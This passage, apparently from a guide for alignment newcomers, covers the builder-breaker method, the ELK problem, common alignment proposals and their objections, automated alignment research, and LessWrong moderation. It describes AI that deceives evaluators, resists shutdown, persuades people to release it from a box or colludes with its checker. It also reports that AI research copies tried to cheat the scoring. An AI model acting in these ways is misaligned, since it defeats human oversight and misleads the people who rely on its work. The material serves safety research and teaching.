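| Complicated reporters | The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think | With a large enough predictor, translating its concepts is more complicated still |
| Slow reporters | The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | The human reasoning that training calls for may be quick to simulate, while a huge predictor is slow to translate |
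| Using results from late in the predictor's calculation | The simulator needs the finished video, which comes last | The predictor may work out that people will be fooled before it works out whether the theft takes place |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, so almost any predictor will do | The simulator could memorise one predictor and output nonsense when attached to any other |
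| Inconsistent answers across scenes | The simulator treats each scene separately | It could also learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply |

Astral Codex Ten explains the fourth idea with an example in which you hire someone to translate Chinese and suspect them of making things up. You play them a recording in Japanese. An honest translator will be stuck, while a fraud may keep inventing fluent translations. But a fraud who can tell Japanese from Chinese will pretend to be stuck too.

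Some counterexamples were weaker than others. ARC thought that a clever set of training questions might still make the simulator too slow, and described its argument against consistency checks as far from conclusive. Its best guess at a practical approach would have used many of the defeated strategies. A newcomer who plays the game should keep the defeated strategies and note what it took to defeat each one.

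One move available to a breaker works against almost any proposal that involves training. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes it as "get what you train for". The breaker supposes that the AI chooses whatever output gets the lowest loss, and asks what that output would look like. For example, if people train a chatbot to be modest by rating how modest it seems, the breaker describes a chatbot that has learned which phrases seem modest. The same page lists nine features that make the vault problem hard. A new strategy had to work when all nine were present or show that some of them could not occur together.

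### The game tree

While ARC applied the method to one problem, John Wentworth had MATS fellows apply it to all of alignment in an exercise called the game tree, which *MATS Models* describes. Participants list strategies for making AI safe, and under each one they write how it fails, a way to patch each failure, and how each patch fails. If a strategy depends on an assumption about the world, they write down the evidence for and against that assumption.

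About 15 people did this in one nested list in a shared document. Wentworth found the result "delightfully chaotic", but many participants complained that it was unmanageable. He thought sticky notes on a wall might have been easier to organise, and that it might help to have some people only look for failures.

Wentworth expected the tree to quickly become unmanageable. When it does, participants are supposed to stop adding to it and look for a difficulty that appears under many strategies. He hoped the tree would help newcomers find these recurring bottlenecks sooner.

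In one surviving tree, *Alignment Game Tree*, someone suggests limiting an AI's impact by giving it five minutes and few resources for each task. The breaker replies, "Agent delegates to another 5min agent (endless chain) or an unbounded agent." The builder tries limiting the successor too, or banning successors, but a ban needs a precise definition of a successor. Another patch is to make the AI truly value finishing within five minutes. The breaker points out that someone would then have to define what it means to care about this, "which is just as hard as aligning the AI in the first place?"

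Three of the tree's seven main strategies have an objection that begins "How do we know". The participants ask how they would know that they had trained a model of human values properly, that an AI had developed a part that cares about human values, or that an AI would stay aligned as it got smarter. A fourth strategy is to define agency mathematically to recognise an AI's goals, and the breaker asks, "What if we think a goal is aligned but it's not?" These four strategies have little in common, but they all need a way to check what an AI has learned, which is the kind of bottleneck Wentworth wanted people to find.

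The tree also shows how uneven a group's effort can be. One participant proposed examining the insides of neural networks and discarding those with bad goals. Nobody wrote anything under this proposal, although the objection about misreading goals, a few lines further down, also applies to it. A branch may be empty only because everyone was working on other branches.

*Technical alignment game tree draft*, which one person wrote mainly to organise their own thoughts, groups strategies by how the AI would be built and what its developers could already do. One branch assumes "unrealistically good interpretability", meaning that researchers can read a network's workings almost perfectly. They could then find the part that searches for plans and point it at a better goal. The objection is that interpretability will probably never be that good, and that if it were, researchers might be able to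 build the search part from scratch. Stating the assumption at the top of the branch makes it easier to see that the strategy depends on it.

### Doing it alone

A written exercise that came after the ELK report adapts the method for one person. Its author, who had also run it as a workshop, thought that looking for flaws in your own proposals was the best substitute for the experiments that usually teach scientists research taste.

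In the builder phase, you write a plausible story about how the world avoids a catastrophe from advanced AI. It can be short, and it can involve laws or agreements as well as technology. In the breaker phase, you make the story more detailed until you find how it fails. Then you repair it or start again.

One example is a proposal to build an oracle, an AI that only makes predictions and never acts. The oracle itself seems safe, since it has no goals in the world to pursue, but it does nothing to stop another company from building an AI six months later that does act. In the repaired proposal, people ask the oracle which research programmes would end badly and how to persuade the people running them to stop.

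The exercise ends there, but a breaker could then ask how anyone would know that the oracle's warnings were honest. Training the oracle on questions that people can check wouldn't be enough, for the reason the vault example showed.

People who can't think of a proposal can start with the breaker phase by writing down what they expect to happen, then looking for a way to prevent it. When a proposal seems to have no flaw, one reader of the exercise suggests asking how a human prisoner would get around the safeguards. If that turns up nothing, the breaker can let the prisoner make ten copies of themselves or think ten times as fast. Comparing the AI to a prisoner keeps the breaker from giving it magical powers.

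The author asks people to set aside what others think during the exercise. The point is to find out what the newcomer personally understands, even though they may feel that experts must be right because they have considered the matter for much longer. This should reduce anchoring on famous researchers' opinions, but it also limits the breaker to failures the newcomer can imagine, and somebody who overlooked a problem as builder will often overlook it as breaker too. The author does recommend showing the notes to other people, especially when no flaw turns up.

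### How the method goes wrong

A breaker can assume too much. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it approaches a diamond. The breaker says the AI may learn to care about the reward and start manipulating the people who give it. That is possible, but one researcher argued that an AI that had already learned about the world from text would probably connect its early rewards with diamonds, and that later training would strengthen this connection. If so, the simple method might work. The researcher said that players who accept one speculative danger after another end up considering only a small and convoluted set of the possible solutions.

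The critic was replying to Abram Demski, who had written about builder-breaker in a September 2022 post that LessWrong lists under *Deconfusion*. Demski answered that the rules allow the builder to make this kind of argument or run an experiment. He was less hopeful that experiments on present AI would settle what much more capable systems will do. The critic agreed that the complaint was about how people tend to play the game rather than its rules.

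Demski also warned that readers mistake breakers' stories for forecasts. Someone who reads many of them might conclude that researchers are confident an AI will seize control of its own reward, when the breakers meant only that nobody had ruled it out.

The worst-case standard suits a claim that a method will work whatever the AI is like. It is a poor test of a more modest claim, such as that a method would catch many of the lies current chatbots tell. A newcomer who abandons a modest project because of one exotic counterexample has applied the wrong standard. It would help to note beside each counterexample whether it is likely or merely possible, and what experiment could determine which.

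People can also start trying to break a proposal too soon, and the builder may then give up on it before anyone has stated a good version. Wentworth's rule against facilitators pointing out failures guards against this. ARC's practice offers some protection too, because when the breaker couldn't defeat a whole class of strategies at once, the builder filled in more details before the breaker attacked a particular version. Demski thought a fiddly technical objection was a good sign, because a breaker who saw a deeper flaw should have raised it first. The section on critique discusses whether experienced critics dismiss newcomers' ideas too early.

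Some patches only move the problem. The builder whose AI had to value finishing in five minutes had replaced "make the AI safe" with "make the AI care about a time limit", and nobody knew how to do either. A proposer can check for this after each repair by asking whether the new part depends on an ability that the original proposal was supposed to provide.

Researchers may also be tempted to treat a bottleneck as important because many people end up at it. Wentworth observed that he, Christiano and another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, had all come by different routes to work on essentially the same subproblem, ontology identification. This means finding out how an AI's concepts correspond to people's, as the direct translator would have to do. Wentworth added that Christiano reached it within months of adopting the builder-breaker method, after years on approaches that Wentworth considered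 dead ends.

That is some evidence that the subproblem matters, but the three people worked in the same small field and could read one another's work, so they don't count as three independent sources. The method may also favour this kind of problem. Breakers at ARC needed clear-cut counterexamples, and it is easier to construct one about a missing diamond than about people who don't know what they want. The ELK report deliberately left out the incoherence of human values, among other subjects, although it predicted that some of these would probably come up again later. It also said it was unclear whether ontology identification made up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

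Nate Soares doubted that solving ELK would remove most of the danger. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he imagines an AI whose abilities suddenly jump and which develops new concepts that the reporter cannot interpret. If the reporter's abilities jump too, people have to keep it honest through the jump, which is much the same problem. Soares was in effect playing breaker against the whole research programme, using a test case that was not central to ARC's game.

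### What players learned

ARC held a contest for new ELK strategies in early 2022, partly to teach people the method, and received 197 proposals. In *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, Holden Karnofsky urged readers to try the "ELK game", hoping it would help ARC find good people to hire and get more of them to ask naive questions. One entrant, who had never written machine-learning code or worked through a textbook on the subject, spent 20 to 30 hours and produced proposals that met the standard for a prize. That suggests someone without much technical training can learn the method, at least on a problem with many worked examples.

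Another participant, who entered soon after moving to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, later reviewed what ELK had taught them. They got most of the value from seeing the builder-breaker method in action. Working out why a training strategy might produce the human simulator taught them more about why alignment is hard than reading general statements of the problem had. ELK also gave junior researchers a shared problem to discuss at meals and weekend retreats. The participant invited a friend to come and work on it, and the friend stayed in the field and later joined Anthropic. The participant couldn't say whether this would have happened anyway.

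The review also says people were confused about whether ELK was the whole of alignment, what else would remain if someone solved it, and whether the reporter would itself have to be dangerously intelligent. The reviewer wasn't persuaded by the case for worst-case reasoning and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they reduced the risk. The reviewer also had some sympathy with the view that so many newcomers working on one problem at once may have done less independent thinking. People who learn to find objections to their own proposals can still become anchored on the problem they practised on.

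The research moved more slowly than ARC had hoped. In December 2021 its researchers were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards solving the problem or understanding why it was hard. Christiano gave a 50% chance that a worst-case solution was possible. In April 2022, after about nine months of work, Mark Xu put the chance of a full solution at perhaps one in three. He said they had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had found no fundamental obstacle. ARC later returned to the vault in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which is about how to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that it will only appear to stay.

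Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of whether builder-breaker improves newcomers' judgement. The praise comes mostly from people who chose to spend many hours on it, and those who gave up have had less reason to write about it. A fair test would give similar newcomers the same amount of time, have only some of them practise the method, and then ask all of them to find the flaws in unfamiliar proposals. Some of those proposals would have to be good, because otherwise a newcomer who had merely learned to object to everything would score well.

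## Checking a proposal against the ideas newcomers repeat most

A newcomer who cannot find the flaw in a proposal may still discover that others have already proposed it and heard the objections. Wentworth (2022), in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, listed the proposals he met most often. He was answering people who wanted to fund almost everyone who asked to work on alignment. They compared this approach to venture capital, where an investor who can't pick winners makes many unrelated bets.

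Wentworth objected that the bets would be correlated. He guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first suggest some way of training an AI to help align AI. If a funder backed 100 of them, about 75 of the bets would tend to succeed or fail together. Other newcomers started with human feedback, or with fixing problems as they came up. People with a background in theory or older kinds of AI tended to reinvent methods for inferring what a person wants from their behavior. Wentworth himself had started there in about 2016. He called the post's contents subjective, tentative impressions, and nobody seems to have checked them with a count.

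*Aren't there easy solutions to AI alignment?* has a similar list of questions that begin "Why can't we just". It is a page on AISafety.info, where specialists and volunteers answer common questions. Together, the two lists cover six ideas that a newcomer should know about before posting.

### Tell the AI to be good

Nobody can write down rules for distinguishing photos of cats from photos of dogs, but a network can learn the difference from examples. Similarly, a chatbot trained on much of what people have written can usually tell kindness from cruelty. An instruction to do what is morally right might therefore convey much more than its literal wording.

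AISafety.info's *Could we tell the AI to do what's morally right?* gives three objections: people disagree about what is right, nobody has a definition precise enough to build into an AI, and developers don't know how to make an AI pursue any particular goal safely and reliably. The last objection would remain even if everyone agreed about ethics, because an AI could know what is right without pursuing it, just as a con artist knows what an honest person would do. An AI that cares about people and one that only imitates caring could get the same rewards, like the two reporters in the previous section's vault example.

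In *We Need a Consolidated List of Bad AI Alignment Solutions*, a newcomer proposed an AI that follows the Golden Rule. It would treat people as it would want a more powerful agent to treat it, so even an AI that only wanted to make paperclips might leave humanity alone. A commenter replied that the proposal didn't explain how to give the AI this value. The newcomer also noticed that an AI would have to be as clever as a cleverer mind to predict its thoughts. Without that prediction, the proposal was only a general moral principle, and the original question of how to get it into an AI remained.

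Developers now have a training method for something close to this idea. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which people write a set of principles, an AI judges another model's answers by them, and training rewards the answers the judge prefers. It is still uncertain whether the trained model will follow the principles in situations unlike those in its training.

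### Switch it off

People can turn off an ordinary chatbot by shutting down the computers it runs on. This may not work on a system that pursues a goal and can plan ahead, because the system will usually achieve less if someone turns it off. AISafety.info's *Why can't we just turn the AI off* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Even without a fear of death, the system could conclude that it should copy itself elsewhere or hide its intentions.

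Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it. A calculator is corrigible, and some LLMs arguably are too, but nobody has a clear method for making a powerful, goal-directed AI corrigible, even in simple cases. *Can't we just unplug it?* lists further obstacles that don't depend on the AI resisting. The AI may do its damage before anyone can react, people may depend on it too much to turn it off, and somebody has to decide who counts as "we".

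Companies are now building kill switches for AI. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), no single switch can turn off the strongest systems because they run across many computers, and researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads, on its *Safety* news page. Tools like this could help people stop AI systems faster and across scattered hardware, but they don't make the AI willing to stop. Dung and Mai think it is unclear whether current training methods will produce AIs that resist shutdown, and they suggest keeping other training methods in reserve in case they do.

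### Keep it passive

Newcomers suggest making AI safe by limiting its ability to act, such as by giving it no body, cutting it off from the internet, or keeping it in a "box" where it can only talk to one person. LessWrong's moderators called the extreme version, an AI that does nothing at all, a very expensive rock. Like the oracle in the previous section, such an AI couldn't stop anyone else from building one that acts.

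A commenter on the Golden Rule proposal listed the usual objections to keeping an AI in a box. The AI might persuade the person using it to let it out, and that person won't understand the consequences of following its advice as well as the AI does. The box is safest when nothing important comes out of it, but then there is little reason to build the AI.

The best-developed version of passive AI today is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. It would form theories about the world and answer questions with explicit probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it for safety research or as a guard on systems that do act. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary AI for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason to use something else. They also point out that agency might emerge in a capable enough system,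 and that a superintelligent chatbot could persuade people to give it tools. Passive AI is now a serious research direction, but its supporters still have to explain what they would do about the AI that others build.

### Train on human feedback and iterate

Someone who proposes in 2026 to train LLMs on raters' judgements is proposing what most developers already do. The method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, also makes the models more useful, so companies have a commercial reason to pay for it.

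As the vault example showed, feedback is flawed because people reward what looks good to them. Iteration has a separate problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first alignment researchers, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must succeed on the first critical try, because if a sufficiently powerful AI goes wrong, there may be nobody left to fix it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a related comparison between alignment research and physics. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. They gave up this belief after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905, and the mistake had done little harm in the meantime. But if researchers are wrong about the safety of a powerful AI, its developers may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

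Quintin Pope, commenting under Wentworth's post, thought the field was too quick to dismiss ideas without experiments. He thought rewarding an AI for making you smile was a terrible idea that would probably fail, but he complained that nobody had given a clear reason why it was bound to fail. Wentworth replied that nobody can prove such things in such a young field. In his view, one or two people might investigate an unlikely idea, but most should move on.

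### Infer what people want from what they do

People often can't say exactly what they want, but their choices give evidence of it. In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI observes someone's behaviour and works out which preferences would explain it. If θ is a possible set of preferences, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) × P(θ).

To use this formula, the AI needs a model of how people turn preferences into behaviour. Suppose a father loses to his daughter at chess every evening. He may want to win but play badly, or he may want her to enjoy herself and lose on purpose. Both explanations fit the same moves, and watching more games may not show which is right. In general, someone who always chooses the best action for one set of preferences behaves exactly like someone who always chooses the worst action for the opposite set.

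In the cooperative version, the AI's goal is to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows them. This gives the AI a reason to let the person stop it. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. The expected value of acting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI asks first, and the person allows the action only if it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

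This reason weakens as the AI becomes more confident. Suppose it is 99% sure that the action is good, but expects the person to forbid 5% of good actions by mistake. Acting without permission is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, while asking is worth 0.99 × 0.95 × 10, or about 9.4. The AI therefore estimates that it does better by ignoring the person. If that estimate comes from a wrong model of people, the AI ignores them when they need the off switch.

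Developers now mostly infer preferences from explicit judgements. They train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use it to score new ones. Judgements are easier to interpret than everyday behaviour, but a rater who chooses a flattering false answer may want flattery or may not know the answer is false.

### Use one AI to check or align another

The proposals in Wentworth's 75% include training an AI to interpret another AI's internals, to find problems in its plans, or to help design an aligned AI. People can't read everything a fast AI produces, but another AI could. Checking work can also be easier than doing it, as when a mathematician follows a proof they could not have found.

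If developers use one AI to check another, they need a reason to trust the checker. A weak checker may miss what a stronger AI hides, while a strong one raises the original problem of trusting a strong AI. The two might also collude. If the proposal is instead to build an AI that is good at alignment research, that AI would probably speed up other AI research too, and companies already have commercial reasons to build it.

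Wentworth's post called these ideas bad without explaining why. When a commenter asked why, Raemon pointed to a series of other posts by Wentworth, which he described as somewhat rough takes on a few of the ideas. A newcomer told in 2022 that one of these ideas was a known mistake could have struggled to find a full explanation.

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that he didn't think the ideas were crazy or bad at all. He said nobody knew how to make any of them work yet, but they were reasonable directions for someone who wanted to study their open problems. He would tell a newcomer that they were "entire research topics unto themselves" rather than ideas for solving alignment.

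### Combining the ideas

A newcomer who has heard all these objections may suggest using every method at once. Dung and Mai explain that how well this works depends on how independently the methods fail. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add no protection.

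They compared seven techniques with seven conditions that might defeat them:

- developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety;
- AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps;
- AIs start pretending to be aligned early in training;
- AIs collude;
- training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave generally;
- judging work is not much easier than doing it;
- what a model learns in alignment training carries over dangerously to new situations.

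Five of the techniques resemble newcomers' ideas.

| Technique | Similar first idea | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Human feedback | Train on feedback | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback based on written principles | Tell the AI to be good | 6 | 0 |
| A weaker model trains a stronger one | Use AI to align AI | 6 | 0 |
| Two AIs debate before a human judge | Use AI to check AI | 5 | 1 |
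| Scientist AI | Keep it passive | 1 | 2 |

The conditions aren't equally likely or serious, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory, so the numbers are not a ranking. But the first three techniques, which require the fewest resources, share almost all their weaknesses, so combining them would help less than it seems. A proposal to combine methods should therefore name a case in which one method fails and another still works.

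### Three common mistakes

A proposal can avoid every idea on the list and still share their faults. One commenter on the Golden Rule proposal suggested a list of questions that any new approach would have to answer, which may be more useful than a list of rejected ideas.

Many proposals describe what an AI should do but not how to train it to do so. Some are diagrams in which the AI listens to humanity's hopes, develops a moral theory and then makes plans. To check one, a newcomer can ask what each step takes in and what it produces. If the first step takes in text, for example, the proposal needs to specify what form the hopes take in its output. Sometimes a single step requires solving the whole problem. If developers could build an AI that reliably turned what people say into what they mean, they could ask it to find out what humanity wants and do it, and they wouldn't need the rest of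 the diagram.

Yudkowsky objects to plans that are vague about what the AI is supposed to do. If someone says the AI would be useless, the proposer imagines a powerful one, and if someone says it would be dangerous, the proposer imagines a weak one, so the proposer never has to describe a single AI that is both useful and safe. The remedy is to name a task, such as designing a vaccine, and ask whether an AI that can do it could also get around the safeguards. Naming the task also shows how much time the plan has. A method that takes ten years to develop won't help if a competitor releases a dangerous AI in five.

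In his reply, Hubinger identifies the third mistake, which is to present a research topic as a solution. Nicholas Kross commented that someone at a conference had helped them see that their research ideas were topics. LessWrong's moderators advised people who make this mistake to find a smaller question. For choosing one, *Don't try to solve the entire alignment problem*, a page on the reference site Arbital, recommends a contribution stated so clearly that, if it were wrong, somebody could show this today. It also suggests finding a flaw in an existing proposal, since "this is broken or incomplete" is more likely to be true than "this solves everything".

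AISafety.info lists five common ways for proposals to fail, including two that these mistakes don't cover. A method may work only in situations like its training data, or it might work eventually but not on the first attempt. A newcomer whose proposal has a precise training method, a named task and a small question still has to check for both problems.

### Checking one proposal

Here is an invented proposal that contains several of the repeated ideas.

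> Guardian is an AI that protects humanity. It learns what people value by reading their books and conversations. Before any other AI acts, Guardian checks the action and blocks it if it would harm people. Guardian is more intelligent than the AIs it watches, so they cannot fool it. It has no goals of its own and never acts in the world, so it is safe. If it makes a mistake, its developers will switch it off and correct it.

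Guardian's main idea is to use one AI to check another, but the proposal also relies on teaching an AI to be good, keeping it passive and switching it off. Newcomers often repeat these ideas, so the newcomer can look up the existing objections to each one, although the overlap doesn't prove that Guardian would fail.

The proposal lacks a method for training Guardian. Guardian could learn from books what people say they value, but developers would need labeled examples to teach it which actions to block. People can label an action that deletes a customer's files, but they may not be able to correctly label a change to a million-line program, and Guardian will learn any mistakes they make.

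The proposal also describes Guardian's abilities inconsistently. If Guardian is more intelligent than every AI it watches, it is the most capable AI in the world, and the developers need some reason to think they could correct it. If it is weak enough to correct easily, the other AIs may be able to fool it. Guardian can also veto every action any other AI takes, so it isn't passive. When the developers switch it off, they must either stop all the other AIs or let them run unchecked.

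Guardian could also block far more harmless actions than harmful ones. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and that Guardian catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 99 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, or about ten mistakes for every correct block. With that many mistakes, a company might well turn it off or never install it.

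The newcomer could keep the main idea and turn it into a project, for example by testing whether a weaker model can tell when a stronger one has hidden a fault in a program. They could take 200 working programs, have the stronger model plant a fault in half of them, and record where each fault is, so that the labels would be right even where a reader would miss the fault. They would train the weaker model on some types of fault, test it on others, and decide beforehand how many false alarms to allow. If it caught only the types it had trained on, that would be evidence against Guardian. If it also caught the new types, that would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that a checker could catch faults no person would understand.

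### How laboratories took up the most common idea

Researchers had been trying to use AI to align AI for years before Wentworth called it a bad idea. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The same year, Christiano and colleagues proposed splitting hard tasks into pieces so that AI helpers could extend a person's judgement, and Jan Leike and colleagues proposed training AIs to help people evaluate other AIs.

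In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. Later that year, members of the team trained strong models on the imperfect labels of weaker ones, and the strong models often did better than the weaker ones, though not on every task. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, after both leaders had left. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan also relies partly on AIs that help people judge the work of other AIs.

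Anthropic, the company behind Claude, gave the weak-teacher problem to AI researchers in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). It scored each method by the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the best score the student could reach with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 0.75. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000.

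The best method, developed on chat tasks, also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. Some copies also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher.

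Rather like Wentworth's newcomers, the copies quickly settled on similar ideas when Anthropic gave them all the same starting point. They made much less progress that way, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two people. Giving each copy a different vague suggestion helped a lot.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, flattery and power seeking. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods for small models and improved the methods using several public tests. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the copies had never seen.

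For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each and contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while Claude's result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these runs did no better than 30 in which Claude chose its own direction.

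In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version. Sonnet had optimised its data against that same audit, so 65% probably overstates how well the method would work elsewhere.

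OpenAI has also returned to the idea. In Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the company describes a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Was the filter wrong?

These results count against any advice newcomers got in 2022 to forget about using AI to align AI. Within four years, AI systems were finding training methods that reduced deception and flattery in other models, at about $4 an hour for the ten-problem study. A reviewer who turned newcomers away for proposing this may have made many false rejections, although nobody knows how many gave up. Hubinger had already explained in 2022 why the idea deserved work.

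The other reading is that the objection still stands and the laboratories went ahead anyway. Anthropic explains in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself, which is a reason to try automated alignment research whether or not anyone has answered the objection. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in the same month that OpenAI was due to have its research intern.

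Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the most detailed case for the objection. They imagine a series of AIs, each of which helps people decide whether the next is safe. Even if none of the AIs is secretly working against people, the safety assessment may contain serious mistakes that nobody notices. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves those they miss. AIs may also make mistakes that no person would make, so no reviewer would look for them.

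Combining the evidence is hard too. Ten papers may each indicate that the next AI is safe, but if all ten rely on the same wrong assumption about how AIs behave, together they may provide little more evidence than one. Irving, who helped to invent debate, and his co-authors argue in their paper that debate and similar methods don't yet have a good way to combine such evidence.

The two studies from Anthropic don't contradict this, because the researchers chose problems where a score could show whether a method worked. Chen and colleagues contrast these with problems that are hard to supervise, such as ELK. They found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, but noted that their AIs weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

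The evidence fits Hubinger's answer best. Using AI to align AI was a good research topic in 2022, and it is still not a solution. Wentworth's list discouraged people from treating it as either, and someone who accepted the list had little reason to look for what was right in the idea. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Radford Neal had warned that if an experienced person always explains why an idea won't work, a newcomer may stop looking for flaws in the explanation. Neal thought it was easier to question an objection in a paper than one from a mentor. A written list could also make objections easier to question if each entry gave its reasons and a date.

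Any such list also depends on how its authors divide the field. A critic of Arbital's page called it condescending and said that some serious approaches, including inverse reinforcement learning, are bound to look like attempts to solve everything at once. The critic imagined a community that divides AI safety into robots that injure people, offend people and steal. When a researcher arrives with a general theory, the community replies that it would be better to start with a subproblem, such as injuries. The page's author agreed that the page was problematic and probably needed rewriting.

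Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that could help settle the disagreement. Researchers could give AIs problems that experts can judge but other people can't, and see whether the AIs help non-experts reach the right answer. They could also test an AI on research finished after its training data ends, so that the answer is known but the AI hasn't seen it. If AIs did well on work that their supervisors couldn't check unaided, the objection would be much weaker.

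A newcomer with this idea today faces a different difficulty because AIs can already search for better scores on public tests more efficiently than a person can. Anthropic expects the bottleneck to move from having ideas to evaluating them. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no test, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write one. They suggest building a system that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test that the model wouldn't recognise as a test.

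## Getting a first post past forum moderators

A newcomer's first post on LessWrong must pass an automated check for LLM-written text and then a moderator's review before other users can read it.

### What happens to a first post

If the program's score is above a threshold, the site rejects the post automatically and sends the author a standard explanation. Otherwise a member of LessWrong's team reads the post and approves or rejects it. One moderator said in 2025 that they tried to spend only a few minutes on each new user, and that an LLM's writing style was a helpful clue.

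A moderator who rejects a post ticks one or more reasons on a checklist, and the author receives a longer explanation of each. Some authors also get a personal message. The post then goes on a public list. In *[New] Rejected Content Section* (2023), Ruby admitted that the team often disagreed about what to reject.

Ruby thought this system should make newcomers less afraid to post, because the worst outcome is now some feedback from a moderator rather than downvotes from many readers. He advised keeping a first post short, so that newcomers don't write thousands of words before learning of a serious problem. They can also ask in the site's open threads whether people would welcome a post on their idea.

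Authors who disagree with a rejection can message the moderators, raise it in an open thread or write a post about moderation. The moderators promised to listen but did not promise to change their decisions, and they warned in 2023 that they might not answer every message.

Figures on submissions are patchy. In 2025 a moderator put the number of LLM-written posts at four or five a day, somewhat below the later estimates in the first section. In early 2026 a user counted about 12 manual rejections for LLM writing over six months in the public list, compared with 507 posts accepted in February alone, and concluded that LLM text was a small problem. The count left out the far more numerous automatic rejections, so it mostly shows that the program now does this part of the moderators' work.

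### The standard reasons

In 2023 the checklist included these reasons.

| Reason | What moderators object to | What they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Low-quality or beginner-level post about AI | It has no new point, new evidence or good reasoning | Read introductory material |
| Ignores earlier discussion | It repeats familiar arguments, or attacks a view without showing who holds it | Link to earlier posts |
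| Lacks the basics of good reasoning | It makes no predictions, leaves terms vague or expresses no uncertainty | Read the site's introduction |
| Unclear opening | The post is long and the first paragraphs don't give its main point | Start with the point and the best argument for it |
| Muddled reasoning | The premises are strange, or the conclusions don't follow from them | Read more about the subject |
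| Off-topic copy of a blog post | The author wrote it to persuade or entertain a different audience | Rewrite it or add an introduction |

There was also a box for gratuitously offensive posts, with the explanation "Yo, c'mon."

A moderator can apply several of these criteria without judging whether the proposal would work. This saves time, but someone with a good idea and a poor opening paragraph may get the same response as someone with no idea to offer. The team acknowledged that it was stricter about clarity with newcomers than with established users.

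Moderators will usually reject posts that repeat the ideas in the previous section, because they ignore earlier discussion. A commenter on the 2023 rules worried that newcomers would think they weren't allowed to question the site's basic assumptions. In draft advice, the moderators said that newcomers who disagree with a common view should criticise the reasons people give for it, because readers are more interested in critics who understand those reasons.

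### Nine rejected posts

Nine posts about alignment or AI governance from the rejected list, apparently from 2025 and early 2026, give some idea of how moderators apply these reasons. They aren't a random sample, and moderators can give more than one reason for rejecting a post.

| Reason given | Posts |
|---|---:|
| An LLM wrote or edited the post, or helped develop its ideas | 6 |
| The post was mainly a link to work hosted elsewhere | 2 |
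| The post was below the standard for new users or for AI content | 2 |
| Unknown | 2 |

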